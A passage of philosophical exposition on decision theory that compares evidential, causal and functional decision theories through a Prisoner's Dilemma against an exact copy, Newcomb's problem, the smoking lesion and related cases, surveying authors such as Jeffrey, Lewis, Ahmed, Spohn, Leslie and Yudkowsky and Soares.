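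Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in its modern form, applied a version of this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought that once a prisoner has finished deliberating and knows which move she prefers, she knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting. She then learns almost nothing more about his choice by acting on her preference, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate.

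Against an exact copy, self-knowledge of this kind is much less useful. Let *K* be everything that the agent knows about herself before she decides, including her desires, her beliefs and any leaning towards one move. If the copy is deterministic, then:

- P(copy cooperates | *K* and agent cooperates) = 1
- P(copy cooperates | *K* and agent defects) = 0

For *K* to screen off the copy's move, these two probabilities would have to be equal, and they cannot be equal while she considers both moves possible. If she notices an inclination to defect, the copy notices the same inclination, and if she then overrules hers, the copy overrules its own. Susan's craving could be evidence of the lesion before she made up her mind, because the lesion does not change when she resists the craving. The agent's inclination is evidence of the copy's *inclination*, but she needs to know its move.

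The one exception is when she knows herself so well that she can work out her own decision, and therefore the copy's. The move she is certain not to make then has probability zero. Conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero, so its value under EDT is undefined. She can no longer use EDT to compare the two moves, and it would be odd to say that defecting is now the right choice under EDT. If she worked out her decision by reasoning about what to do, she has finished deciding.

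Jeffrey might reply that an agent can decide on one act and perform another. An agent who has decided to cooperate can imagine her finger slipping onto the other button. If each player's slips happen independently, hers is no evidence that the copy slips too, so it would be good news, getting her 5 instead of 3. This reply works for two people with unsteady hands, but two deterministic programs that match perfectly will also make the same slips. The agent should therefore expect that if she slips and defects, the copy will too, and she will get 1.

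Other philosophers have described deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher EDT value. Huttegger reports that if the probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed, an agent in Newcomb's problem almost always ends up taking only the opaque box. Brian Skyrms instead let the evidential link weaken as the agent grew more certain of her choice, in keeping with Eells's idea. He found that she might end up taking both boxes or get stuck before reaching a decision. She could get stuck because the link became so weak as she neared settling on one box that taking both looked better, and then recovered as she moved back towards taking both.

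Huttegger avoids this result by assuming that the agent expects the link to have vanished by the time she stops deliberating, even if she is still undecided. EDT and CDT then agree more often, though they can still conflict when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent. But someone who plays against a deterministic copy has no reason to expect the link to vanish. As long as both moves remain possible, the gap between the two conditional probabilities stays at 1. This is the case of fixed probabilities, in which deliberation leads to cooperation.

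The tickle defence does work on copies that choose partly by chance, provided that each already knows its exact probability of cooperating. It then learns nothing more about the other's move from its own, so EDT, like CDT, recommends defecting. The defence should also lower *q* for many pairs of ordinary people. If two friends are alike only in being warm-hearted, each can feel her own warmth before she starts to calculate, and she may learn little more about her friend from what she then decides.

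### News about the other player

An agent can also lose her evidential reason to cooperate by learning about the other player from a source other than her own choice. Oesterheld illustrates this with a variant of Hofstadter's game for twenty people. A player who cooperates adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, and a player who defects adds $5 to her own. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

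One player writes a C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker has been predicting people's answers for years and is almost always right. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and hands back the card in case she wants to change it. If his forecast is much better evidence than her own choice, she should expect about one other cooperator whatever she writes. Cooperating would then get her about $2 and defecting about $7, so she defects. But he has been telling all the other players his forecasts too, and most of them defect for the same reason.

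Oesterheld sums this up by saying that "lack of knowledge is evidential power." The player's choice was evidence about the others only because she did not yet know what they would do. Each player would gain by hearing a forecast if nobody else did, but they all lose when everyone hears one. Oesterheld thinks they would do better to commit in advance to cooperating whatever the postal worker tells them.

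An exact copy is less vulnerable to this kind of news. Suppose the postal worker tells both copies that the other will probably defect. They have received the same information, so they will still make the same move, and the agent's own choice remains better evidence than the forecast. Cooperating is still worth 3 to her and defecting 1. Her choice stops being evidence only if the news means the copies' moves no longer have to match, or if it is certain enough to reveal what she will do. For example, if she alone learns how the copy has moved, she should defect according to EDT.

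### Evidence without identity

None of these calculations depends on whether the agent and her copy are the same person. They use the payoffs to one player and the probability that the other player's move matches hers. In the copy case, the agent counts joint cooperation as 3, her own payoff, rather than 6, the two players' total. She doesn't have to think of the copy's winnings as her own or its choice as something she does.

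Lewis's list of replicas shows how little EDT requires of the other player. If a row of beads reliably matched the agent's choice, and she got the million only when the beads came out as "leave the thousand", EDT would recommend leaving the thousand. Yet few people would conclude that the beads were part of her. EDT also recommends cooperating with anyone whose *q* is above 5/7, including a stranger who matches her choice 72% of the time and is plainly a second agent.

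Oesterheld sometimes describes the agent's choice in stronger terms, as a choice between two worlds. In one, the algorithm in her brain returns "cooperate", and in the other it returns "defect", so her choice determines what all her copies do. A follower of EDT can agree that these are the only two possible worlds without claiming to determine what the copy does. She only needs to believe that her own cooperation would be a sign of the copy's. Someone who took the algorithmic view would also cooperate, but because they believed their choice determined the copy's, so the fact that both cooperate would not be evidence of which of them was right about what an agent is.

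## The causal case for defecting, and what determinism does to it

A follower of CDT can accept that her move is excellent evidence of the copy's, and can even be certain that the two will match. She still defects, because she doesn't think she has a reason to cooperate just because cooperating would be evidence that the copy cooperates too.

### Why certainty makes no difference to Lewis

Under CDT, if the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is 1 + *p* more. If the agent starts out 99% sure that the copy will cooperate, the two values are 2.97 and 4.96. Her decision to defect is evidence that the copy will defect too, so *p* drops to 0. The values are then 0 and 1, and she has no reason to change her mind. If she leaned towards cooperating instead, *p* would rise to 1 and the values would be 3 and 5. Defecting is therefore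 worth more at every stage of her deliberation.

Carlsmith objects that CDT compares the acts using payoffs the agent shouldn't expect. If she is sure that her copy's choice will match hers, she should expect 1 from defecting, not 4.96. A causal theorist can agree, because he uses the calculation to find how much better off the agent would be if she defected than if she cooperated, which is 1 + *p*, and not to predict her payoff.

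Even certainty of a match would not lead Lewis to cooperate, because a prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". This relies on a distinction between two sentences:

- If I defect, my copy defects.
- If I were to defect, my copy would defect.

An agent can be certain that its copy's choice will match its own even if changing its own choice would not change the copy's. Similarly, if two accurate clocks hang in different rooms and one shows noon, so does the other, but pushing one clock's hands forward to one o'clock would not move the other's. Philosophers call claims about what would happen if something were different *counterfactuals*, and the formula of causal decision theory (CDT) uses only these. An agent can therefore go from 90% to 100% sure of a match without changing anything in the formula.

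A friend who can see what the copy is doing and wants the agent to do well will wish that she would defect, whichever button the copy presses, and she knows this without asking him. Carlsmith finds a similar story about Newcomb's boxes appealing, although he rejects CDT. With an exact copy, however, the friend's wish is odd, because if he has seen the copy cooperate, he knows that the agent will cooperate too. If he called out to her, she would have information that the copy lacked, and the two would no longer be facing the same choice.

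### Why the defectors are not rich

Two copies that follow CDT get 1 each, while two copies that follow EDT get 3 each. Critics therefore ask causal theorists "Why Ain'cha Rich?", the title of a 1981 paper by Lewis. The forum post *Why one-box?* points out that someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes can agree that rationality is about winning, and that winning means getting the most utility, but still dispute the comparison of payoffs.

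The causal theorist replies that the two kinds of agent never had the same opportunities. A follower of CDT has a copy that defects, so she can get 0 or 1, and she takes the 1. A follower of EDT has a copy that cooperates, so she can get 3 or 5, and she takes the 3. On this view, the CDT follower chooses better even though she ends up with less. Causal theorists add that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Similarly, if someone paid people to believe that Paris is in Ohio, the believers would get rich, but their belief would still be false.

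In the copy case, the agent's opportunities are poor because the other player reasons exactly as she does, not because anyone rewards irrationality. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, recalls that he accepted the causalist reply for decades, but that it now sounds "self-pitying" to him. A causal theorist can answer that the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has the same feature. Two rational strangers get 1 each and two irrational ones may get 3 each, but this doesn't make the irrational players' choices rational.

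The reply shows that comparing the two groups' winnings is not a fair test by itself. But it assumes that a cooperator could have won 5, and no one playing against a perfect deterministic copy ever wins 5. Whether the cooperator gave up 5 depends on what would have happened if she had defected.

### What would have happened otherwise

Carlsmith imagines offering a program ten million dollars to write something on its whiteboard that its copy doesn't write. The program will fail, because the copy will try all the same tricks. He concludes that an agent who thinks "even if he cooperates, I would do better to defect" has misunderstood her situation. In his view, she *controls* the copy's whiteboard for all practical purposes, since she can put any sentence on it by writing that sentence on her own.

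Carlsmith extends this control to the past. Suppose the authorities make the copy on Monday and the players choose on Friday. What Monday's program does with Friday's inputs is already settled on Monday. Carlsmith is a *compatibilist*, so he thinks people can choose freely even if earlier events determine their choices. On his view, the agent freely picks a move on Friday, and it is the move Monday's program was always going to make. She could check this afterwards by running an untouched backup. Carlsmith thinks she has decided what was true of the past all along, without changing it.

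But determinism rules out more than Carlsmith needs. Given the program and its inputs, each player can make only one move, so three of the four cells in the payoff table are impossible. If the copies are going to defect, joint cooperation is just as impossible as a mismatch. But the agent knows that the moves will match and doesn't yet know which move both copies will make. This is enough for EDT, which works from what she believes. CDT also needs an account of what would happen if she made the move that determinism rules out.

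*Decision-making under determinism* explains why this is hard to supply. A causal theorist wants to hold fixed everything outside the agent's causal control, including the past, the laws of nature and anything a twin has already done. But if the laws are deterministic, they and the past together entail what the agent will do, so nobody can consistently hold both fixed and vary her choice.

*Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (2021) explains that Lewis thought people can do things such that, if they did them, a law of nature would be broken. They would not break the law themselves, because the breach would come before the act and they would not cause it. Philosophers call such a breach a *local miracle*. On this view, if a cooperating agent in the copy case had defected, a local miracle would have occurred in her machine shortly beforehand. Nothing unusual would have happened in the copy's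 machine, so the copy would still have cooperated and the agent would have got 5.

This gives CDT the counterfactual it needs, but the agent has to evaluate defecting by imagining something like a malfunction in her machine alone. That seems a strange basis for a decision, since she doesn't expect a malfunction and can't cause one. Lewis could reply that everyday counterfactuals work the same way. In a deterministic world, "if I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" also describes something that the past and the laws of nature ruled out.

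The alternative view, which *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* credits to Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, is that if the agent had defected, the world would have been different long before anyone copied her. Whether the copy would also have defected depends on what else stays the same. If both machines would still have been running one program correctly, that program would have been different and the copy would have defected too. But if the different past would only have made the agent's machine malfunction, the copy would still have cooperated.

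### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this difficulty into a counterexample to CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a woman called Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition *P*:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

*P* is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday causes Suzie to take Bet 2 now. Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that the past causally determines which one she takes.

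If *p* is now the probability of *P*, Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever *p* is, and Suzie can't affect yesterday, so CDT seems to recommend Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false, so she loses $1 and can never win the $10. If she takes Bet 2, *P* is true and she wins $1.

As in the copy case, dominance favours an act partly because of an outcome that will not occur. But the bet is a stronger objection to CDT, because it would be a contradiction for Suzie to take Bet 1 when yesterday's world caused her to take Bet 2. Two machines could give different outputs without contradiction, since one might malfunction. A causal theorist could therefore concede that Suzie should take Bet 2 and still defect against a copy.

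Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep CDT's counterfactuals but distinguish those relevant to choice from those that are not. An obvious one to discard is that, in a world whose past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she would win $10 if she took Bet 1. Without it, Bet 1 can only lose $1 and Bet 2 can only win $1. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that their proposal handles Ahmed's cases but doubts that it still recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

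A causal theory that lets an agent ignore every state incompatible with her act could end up recommending cooperation with a copy. Suppose she is certain that her copy is perfect and will not malfunction. When she evaluates defecting, she then ignores the possibility that the copy cooperates. That leaves her comparing 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so she cooperates. To keep recommending defection, the theory would have to let her ignore states that *determine* her act but not states that merely match it.

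Other causal theorists have revised the theory of counterfactuals. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account on which, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the universe would have started out the same. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* lays out his account and rejects it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two repairs. One adds *impossible worlds*, imagined situations in which contradictions can be true, so that the laws can stay true when the agent does what they rule out. The other redescribes the bets with *rigid designators*, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, appeals to how counterfactuals depend on context. These proposals are meant to stop CDT from giving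 bad advice about the laws and the past. As long as they also hold the copy's move fixed, the agent still gains 1 + *p* by defecting.

*Counterfactual Decision Theory* goes further and separates counterfactuals from causation. Under determinism, if the agent had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different, though her act causes neither. Someone who accepts this and agrees with Dorr about the past can recommend Bet 2. She could also cooperate with a copy if she thought its move depended on hers in the same way.

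### Leslie's mirror universe

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, had already argued for a dependence of this kind between replicas. He imagines coming to what looks like a giant mirror and feeling flesh when he pushes against it. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure facing him is an exact replica of him with left and right reversed. When Leslie kills a bird with a stone, his replica kills another.

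Leslie claims that by throwing a stone, he can *ensure* that his double in the other half of the universe throws one too. The double's own hand throws the second stone, just as the double's own fear makes him run from a snake. In the same way, Leslie can ensure that a chicken's neck is wrung in the other half by wringing one in his own. He calls this *quasi-causation*. It runs in both directions, since the double equally ensures what Leslie does, and it can run backwards in time if the double acts first.

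In Leslie's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, he sits opposite a computer that replicates him and his surroundings so well that its screen looks like a mirror. Each player has two buttons, CONFESS and DON'T. If both press CONFESS, Leslie gets a thousand minutes of freedom, and if both press DON'T, he gets a million. If he alone confesses, he gets the million and the thousand, and if only the replica confesses, he gets nothing. He tests the replica with odd movements and feints, and it matches him, so he thinks the sensible thing is to press DON'T.

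Leslie then replaces the computer with an actor who watches him and tries to do the same. His choice now causes the other player's, though the actor might make a mistake. One could still draw the four cells and notice that CONFESS is a thousand minutes better whatever the actor does. Leslie says that anyone who follows this argument will spend a long time in prison. He thinks the argument is equally mistaken when applied to the replica, because quasi-causation guarantees results just as well as causation does.

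The replica doesn't have to be perfect. Leslie would still press DON'T if it went wrong 8% of the time, whether because of irregular voltage or because the model was crude. If confessing alone added just one minute to the million, a replica would only need to be right slightly more than 50.00005% of the time. He therefore applies the idea to ordinary people. If all his party's supporters were exactly like him, his staying in bed on election day would ensure the loss of tens of millions of votes, although it would cause the loss of only one. Real voters are much less alike, but he thinks his vote could still quasi-cause hundreds of others, including some for the other party.

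Leslie insists that quasi-causation is more than evidence of what his double will do, because if he were to throw a stone, his double *would* throw one too. If this counterfactual is true, a version of CDT that relies on counterfactuals has reason to recommend DON'T. But Lewis could deny it and say that if Leslie had kept hold of his stone, there would have been a local miracle in his half of the universe, and the double would have thrown anyway. Leslie might have the stronger argument in the mirror universe if symmetry is itself a law of nature there. No such law connects two copies of a program, though. They match because they started out alike and each then followed the ordinary laws separately.

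Quasi-causation differs from evidence in one way. Suppose that certain genes cause both smoking and a disease. Leslie denies that a person who smokes thereby quasi-causes his identical twin to develop the disease. On his view, behaviour can quasi-cause other behaviour with similar causes, but it can't quasi-cause those causes. This lets Leslie endorse both smoking and cooperating without relying on the tickle defence. A causal theorist will ask why the line falls there, since the agent can't affect her copy's move any more than she can affect its genes. The rule also seems to leave out Ahmed's bet, because the state of the world yesterday is a cause of Suzie's choice and not a replica of it. Yet the case for Bet 2 is at least as strong as the case for DON'T.

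It is hard to see what quasi-causation adds to evidence when replicas are imperfect, since a match that holds 60% of the time ensures very little. Leslie writes that quasi-causal correlations "are simply non-magical behavioural similarities under another name". A causal theorist can accept this description and still press CONFESS. She can say that Leslie's tests with his tongue and arms showed how well he could predict the replica, which is not the same as influencing it.

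### Not knowing which copy one is

A causal theorist who wants to cooperate can look for a reason that counts under CDT. One suggestion comes from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent, so the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, leaving the thousand dollars causes the predictor to put a million in the real person's box, and CDT can recommend leaving the money. Carlsmith objects that this only works if the simulation cares about the real person.

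The same problem arises in the copy case. Suppose the players are in an east room and a west room, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be in either. In each room, cooperating is worth 3*p* to her and defecting is worth 1 + 4*p*. Averaging over the two rooms leaves these values unchanged, so she still gains 1 + *p* by defecting.

Her uncertainty would matter if both players cared only about whoever was in the east room. If she were in the west room, her cooperating would give the east player 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p* on average, and her defecting would give him 1 − *p*. Averaged over the two rooms, cooperating is worth (5 + *p*)/2 and defecting (2 + 3*p*)/2. Cooperating is better by (3 − 2*p*)/2, which is positive for every *p*. But this gives the players a common aim, whereas the copy case requires each to care only about itself. Even with a common aim, the agent is one physical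 system that doesn't know where it is, so the argument doesn't depend on the algorithmic view.

### Binding oneself before the copying

An agent who expects to be copied can do better by committing herself on Monday, before the copying, to cooperate with any copy of herself. The machine copies the commitment along with everything else, so both players cooperate on Friday. CDT supports this because she is still a single physical system on Monday, and her commitment causes both later moves. If she counts either of the later players as her future self, she can expect a payoff of 3 instead of 1.

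The commitment must be irreversible, or each copy will repeat the causal calculation on Friday and defect. It must also come before the copying. If she first hears about the game on Tuesday, after the copying, she could still bind herself, and her copy would do the same. But her binding would not cause the copy's, so a follower of CDT would have no reason to do it.

This makes it rational under CDT to *become* a cooperator, but not to cooperate on Friday if one is still free to choose. Carlsmith says his own reason for cooperating is different. He thinks it is a direct argument for the act, which he could make equally well before or after the copying.

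### The revised causal theories of Spohn and Poellinger

Spohn wants CDT to recommend the act itself. He distinguishes a *decision*, which is a state of mind made up of beliefs, desires and an intention, from the act it causes. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't form the intention. Spohn's solution is to decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. This decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money outweighs the illness.

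Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. He supposes that the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the act, so deciding to take only the opaque box causes the million to be there. Eells had supposed instead that some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, so that the agent's knowledge of her own decision screens off the prediction from her act. Spohn compares this to a perverse world in which smoking is harmless but the desire to smoke causes cancer. A rational person there would have good reason not to want to smoke, and so would not smoke.

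But the predictor has usually made the prediction before the agent starts to deliberate. Spohn answers that she may have been committed all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation may only reveal this commitment to her. Similarly, people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before they consider the question. Spohn admits that this answer may be the weak part of his account.

For copies, the commitment would have to exist before the copying so that both machines could inherit it. If each copy decides afterwards, there are two decisions with an earlier common cause, as in Eells's picture, and defecting is the better choice. Spohn's solution is therefore close to binding oneself in advance, except that the agent doesn't have to do anything on Monday. It doesn't require the algorithmic view either, because the commitment is a state of one physical system that the copying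 duplicates.

Spohn also proposed a solution for games, the *dependency equilibrium*. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) defines it as a joint belief about everyone's moves under which each player's move has the highest expected payoff, when the payoff of each move is calculated on the assumption that the player makes it. If both players are certain that their moves match, each expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Joint defection is also one if they believe that their moves are independent.

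In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn with a proposal he thinks stays closer to the original story. A causal model usually represents a choice by setting the act and tracing its effects. Poellinger adds the agent's *non-causal* knowledge to the model and concludes that she should take only the opaque box. In the copy case, the obvious addition is her knowledge that the two moves match. If the model holds that knowledge fixed as she considers each act, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1, even if neither copy committed to anything beforehand.

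Treutlein counts both theories as variants of CDT that recommend cooperation between programs with identical code. A stricter causal theorist will doubt that Poellinger's theory is a form of CDT, since its recommendation depends on a link that isn't causal. Poellinger's theory also comes closest to the algorithmic view, because one natural explanation of the link is that both machines compute the same function, a relation known in FDT as *subjunctive dependence*. But the agent only has to know that the outputs agree, and she can know this while thinking of her copy as someone else.

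## Decision theories that treat the agent as an algorithm

Poellinger's agent knows that her copy's move matches hers. The moves match because both players compute the same function, and timeless, updateless and functional decision theory start from this fact.

A follower of CDT asks which physical act would cause the best outcome, and a follower of EDT asks which act would be the best news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that she instead ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. When she plays against an exact copy, she notices that the copy is reasoning the same way she is. If that reasoning ends in cooperating, both cooperate and she gets 3, and if it ends in defecting, both defect and she gets 1. So she concludes that she should cooperate, without giving the copy's payoff any weight.

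Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009, and Soares and Fallenstein trace it to two ideas. The first is to choose a *policy*, a rule that gives an act for every possible observation, instead of a single act. David Gauthier had argued for something similar in 1994. The second is to treat a choice as fixing the output of an algorithm, not the movement of one piece of hardware. Soares and Fallenstein credit this idea to Yudkowsky, whose *Timeless Decision Theory* appeared in 2010, and independently to Spohn, though Spohn wrote about states of mind rather than algorithms. Functional decision theory (FDT) combines the two ideas.

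### The graph for two copies

The difference from CDT is easiest to see on a graph of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each node stands for a fact, and an arrow from one node to another means the second fact depends on the first. To evaluate an option, the agent sets one node to a chosen value, cuts any arrows leading into it, and works out what changes among the facts that depend on it. Pearl calls this an *intervention* and writes it as *do*.

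Here is the copy case as a follower of CDT might draw it:

```
            shared source code
              /            \
             v              v
       agent's act      copy's act
              \            /
               v          v
             agent's payoff
```

She intervenes on "agent's act", which cuts the arrow from the source code to her act. No arrow runs from her act to the copy's, so the copy's probability of cooperating stays at *p* whatever she chooses. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + *p* more than cooperating, as before.

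A follower of FDT draws this graph:

```
      output of the decision function
              /            \
             v              v
       agent's act      copy's act
              \            /
               v          v
             agent's payoff
```

She intervenes on the top node, so both acts change together. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the advice as a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In Pearl's notation, the two theories use these formulas:

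- CDT value of *A* = Σ P(*S* | *do*(act = *A*)) × *u*(*A*, *S*)
- FDT value of *A* = Σ P(*S* | *do*(*F* = *A*)) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Here *F* is the output of the agent's decision function, given the information she has. Setting *F* to "cooperate" makes the copy cooperate with probability 1, so cooperating is worth 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3. Setting it to "defect" makes the copy defect, so defecting is worth 0 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 1.

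Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculation can refer to its own output, *F*, without circularity, because the agent only needs a name for the output and doesn't have to know its value in advance. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

The graph can also represent an imperfect match. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. The opponent's act then depends on both the function and a source of randomness. Since 80% is above the threshold of 5/7, FDT recommends cooperating, as EDT does.

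### Subjunctive dependence

Like Hofstadter's two schoolchildren, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will agree on 6288 + 1048. Even if their designs differ, both will display 7336 if they are working properly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, but Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on different sides of the universe that would still agree, even though aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves built one of them. Exact copies do have a common cause, because someone copied one from the other. A causal theorist can therefore explain why they match without mentioning subjunctive dependence.

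Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match does not establish subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

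Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the two theories in terms of types and tokens. A *type* is a general pattern, such as a word, and a *token* is one instance of it, such as a single printed copy of that word. A follower of CDT imagines changing one token, her own act, whereas a follower of FDT imagines changing the type.

The argument from dominance assumes that the copy's move stays fixed when the agent's move changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. They instead hold fixed the link between the moves, so switching from cooperating to defecting lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 1. They argue that every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, so we can't use dominance to choose between the theories. This seems right, but it means FDT's version isn't neutral either. A causal theorist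 can add that calculators do malfunction, and that Lewis's local miracle is much like a malfunction.

Levinstein and Soares look for a case in which the dominated act is more clearly the best one. Death, who predicts people's movements perfectly, tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Mount Olympus, and she will survive only if Death has gone somewhere else. In either city, surviving is worth 1,000 to her and dying is worth 0. On Olympus, surviving is worth −1 because the climb is expensive, but dying is worth 500 because she gets to talk to the gods. Wherever Death has gone, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT rules out the climb. But she knows that Death will be waiting wherever she goes, so she can expect 0 in the cities and 500 on Olympus. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing. Anyone who agrees accepts that a dominated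 act can be the best choice when someone else's position is sure to match one's own choice, as the copy's move does.

### How the theory differs from evidential decision theory

In the copy case, FDT gives the same values as EDT. The two theories differ when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. A lesion, for instance, doesn't compute Susan's decision, so setting her function's output to "smoke" doesn't change the probability that she has the lesion. FDT therefore allows her to smoke without relying on the tickle defence.

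Yudkowsky argued that even a follower of CDT would treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently if she could commit in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she would commit to taking only the opaque box, just as, before being copied, she would commit to cooperating. But she would not commit to giving up smoking, because giving up would not improve her chances of avoiding cancer.

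Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless advise philosophers to drop the smoking lesion, because it works only if Susan is unsure of her own desires. They prefer a case called *XOR blackmail*. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. The predictor explains this in the letter. After she receives it, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does not affect whether she has termites, and it would still be evidence even if she knew her own desires perfectly. FDT and CDT recommend refusing.

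FDT also differs from both older theories in how it treats new information. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent will leave the thousand when she sees the million. An agent who sees two full boxes will get $1,000 more by taking both. EDT and CDT both recommend this, which is also the most common view among philosophers. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who reason this way can expect only $11,000, because they will nearly always find the second box empty. People who would leave the thousand can expect $990,010.

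FDT recommends leaving it. The agent evaluates her response to a full box as if she didn't know the box was full. Decision theorists call such a theory *updateless*. Someone who finds this advice absurd can still accept FDT's argument for cooperating with a copy, because there neither player observes anything that depends on its own choice.

### Eight kinds of decision theory

In a 2021 exchange, Scott Garrabrant sorted decision theories by three questions: whether they are evidential or causal, whether they update on observations, and whether they treat the agent as a physical system or an algorithm. This gives eight combinations, shown here with what each recommends in the copy case:

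| | Physical agent | Algorithmic agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal, updates** | CDT: defect | Timeless decision theory: cooperate |
| **Causal, doesn't update** | Updateless CDT: defect | FDT: cooperate |
| **Evidential, updates** | EDT: cooperate | Algorithmic EDT: cooperate |
| **Evidential, doesn't update** | Updateless EDT: cooperate | Updateless decision theory, as Dai intended it: cooperate |

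Six of the eight theories recommend cooperating. Whether a theory updates doesn't affect its recommendation, and how it views the agent matters only if the theory is causal.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, doubt that the question about the agent matters to evidentialists at all. Evidence about what you decide here and now is also evidence about what agents like you decide in situations like yours, and the reverse is true too. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, which replaces the intervention with an ordinary conditional probability:

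Value of *A* = Σ P(*S* | *F* = *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

In the copy case, this again gives a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. An agent can therefore think of herself as an algorithm and still choose on evidential grounds.

The two evidential versions may recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. Most smokers in the statistics never consulted a decision theory, so Susan may learn less about the lesion from the output of her decision function than from the fact that she smokes. Dai's theory does seem to differ from updateless EDT in this case, and MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group Dai's theory with FDT.

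### Whether the agent has to be the algorithm

Levinstein and Soares say that functional decision theorists think of agents as instances of a decision algorithm. This is weaker than saying that the agent *is* the algorithm, since a particular machine can be an instance of an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares are even more cautious, taking no position on what kind of thing a computation is. They do describe both players as implementing the same logical object, but only to simplify the explanation.

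FDT's formula requires a graph in which two acts depend on one function, and it counts one player's payoff. It doesn't specify which part of the graph is the agent.

MacDermott and colleagues make this clearer by adding to the graph a node for the mechanism behind each ordinary node. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's rule for deciding. In their version of the copy case, both players have the same source code, which each machine compiles, or translates, into a working rule. Changing the agent's rule can then mean either of two things:

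- **Physical reading:** her own machine compiles the code differently. The copy's rule stays the same, because the source code is a common cause of both rules and she has changed only one of its effects.
- **Logical reading:** the code compiles differently everywhere. An arrow then runs from her rule to the copy's, so the copy's rule changes too.

The same causal calculation leads to defection on the physical reading and cooperation on the logical one. Both graphs still contain two players, each with its own rule and move. The logical graph adds a dependence between them but doesn't merge them into one agent.

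So someone who takes the physical view can follow FDT, but she needs a reason to calculate as if she could set the function's output and not just her own machine's. Levinstein and Soares argue that because she is free to cooperate or defect, she controls her algorithm, and therefore also her copy's, since it is the same algorithm. A causal theorist will object that she is only free to choose what one machine does, and that she doesn't control the function's output, just as a calculator doesn't control the answer to a sum.

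Someone who believes she is the algorithm has an easier reply, because on her view the function's output is her decision. Her belief gives her a reason to intervene where FDT requires, but the calculation is the same without it.

### Outputs that a function cannot have

On either view of the agent, FDT requires her to suppose something impossible. If her decision function gives "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate defecting, she must ask what would happen if the function gave an output that it mathematically cannot give. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. Her supposition violates the laws of logic, not just a law of nature as Lewis's local miracle does.

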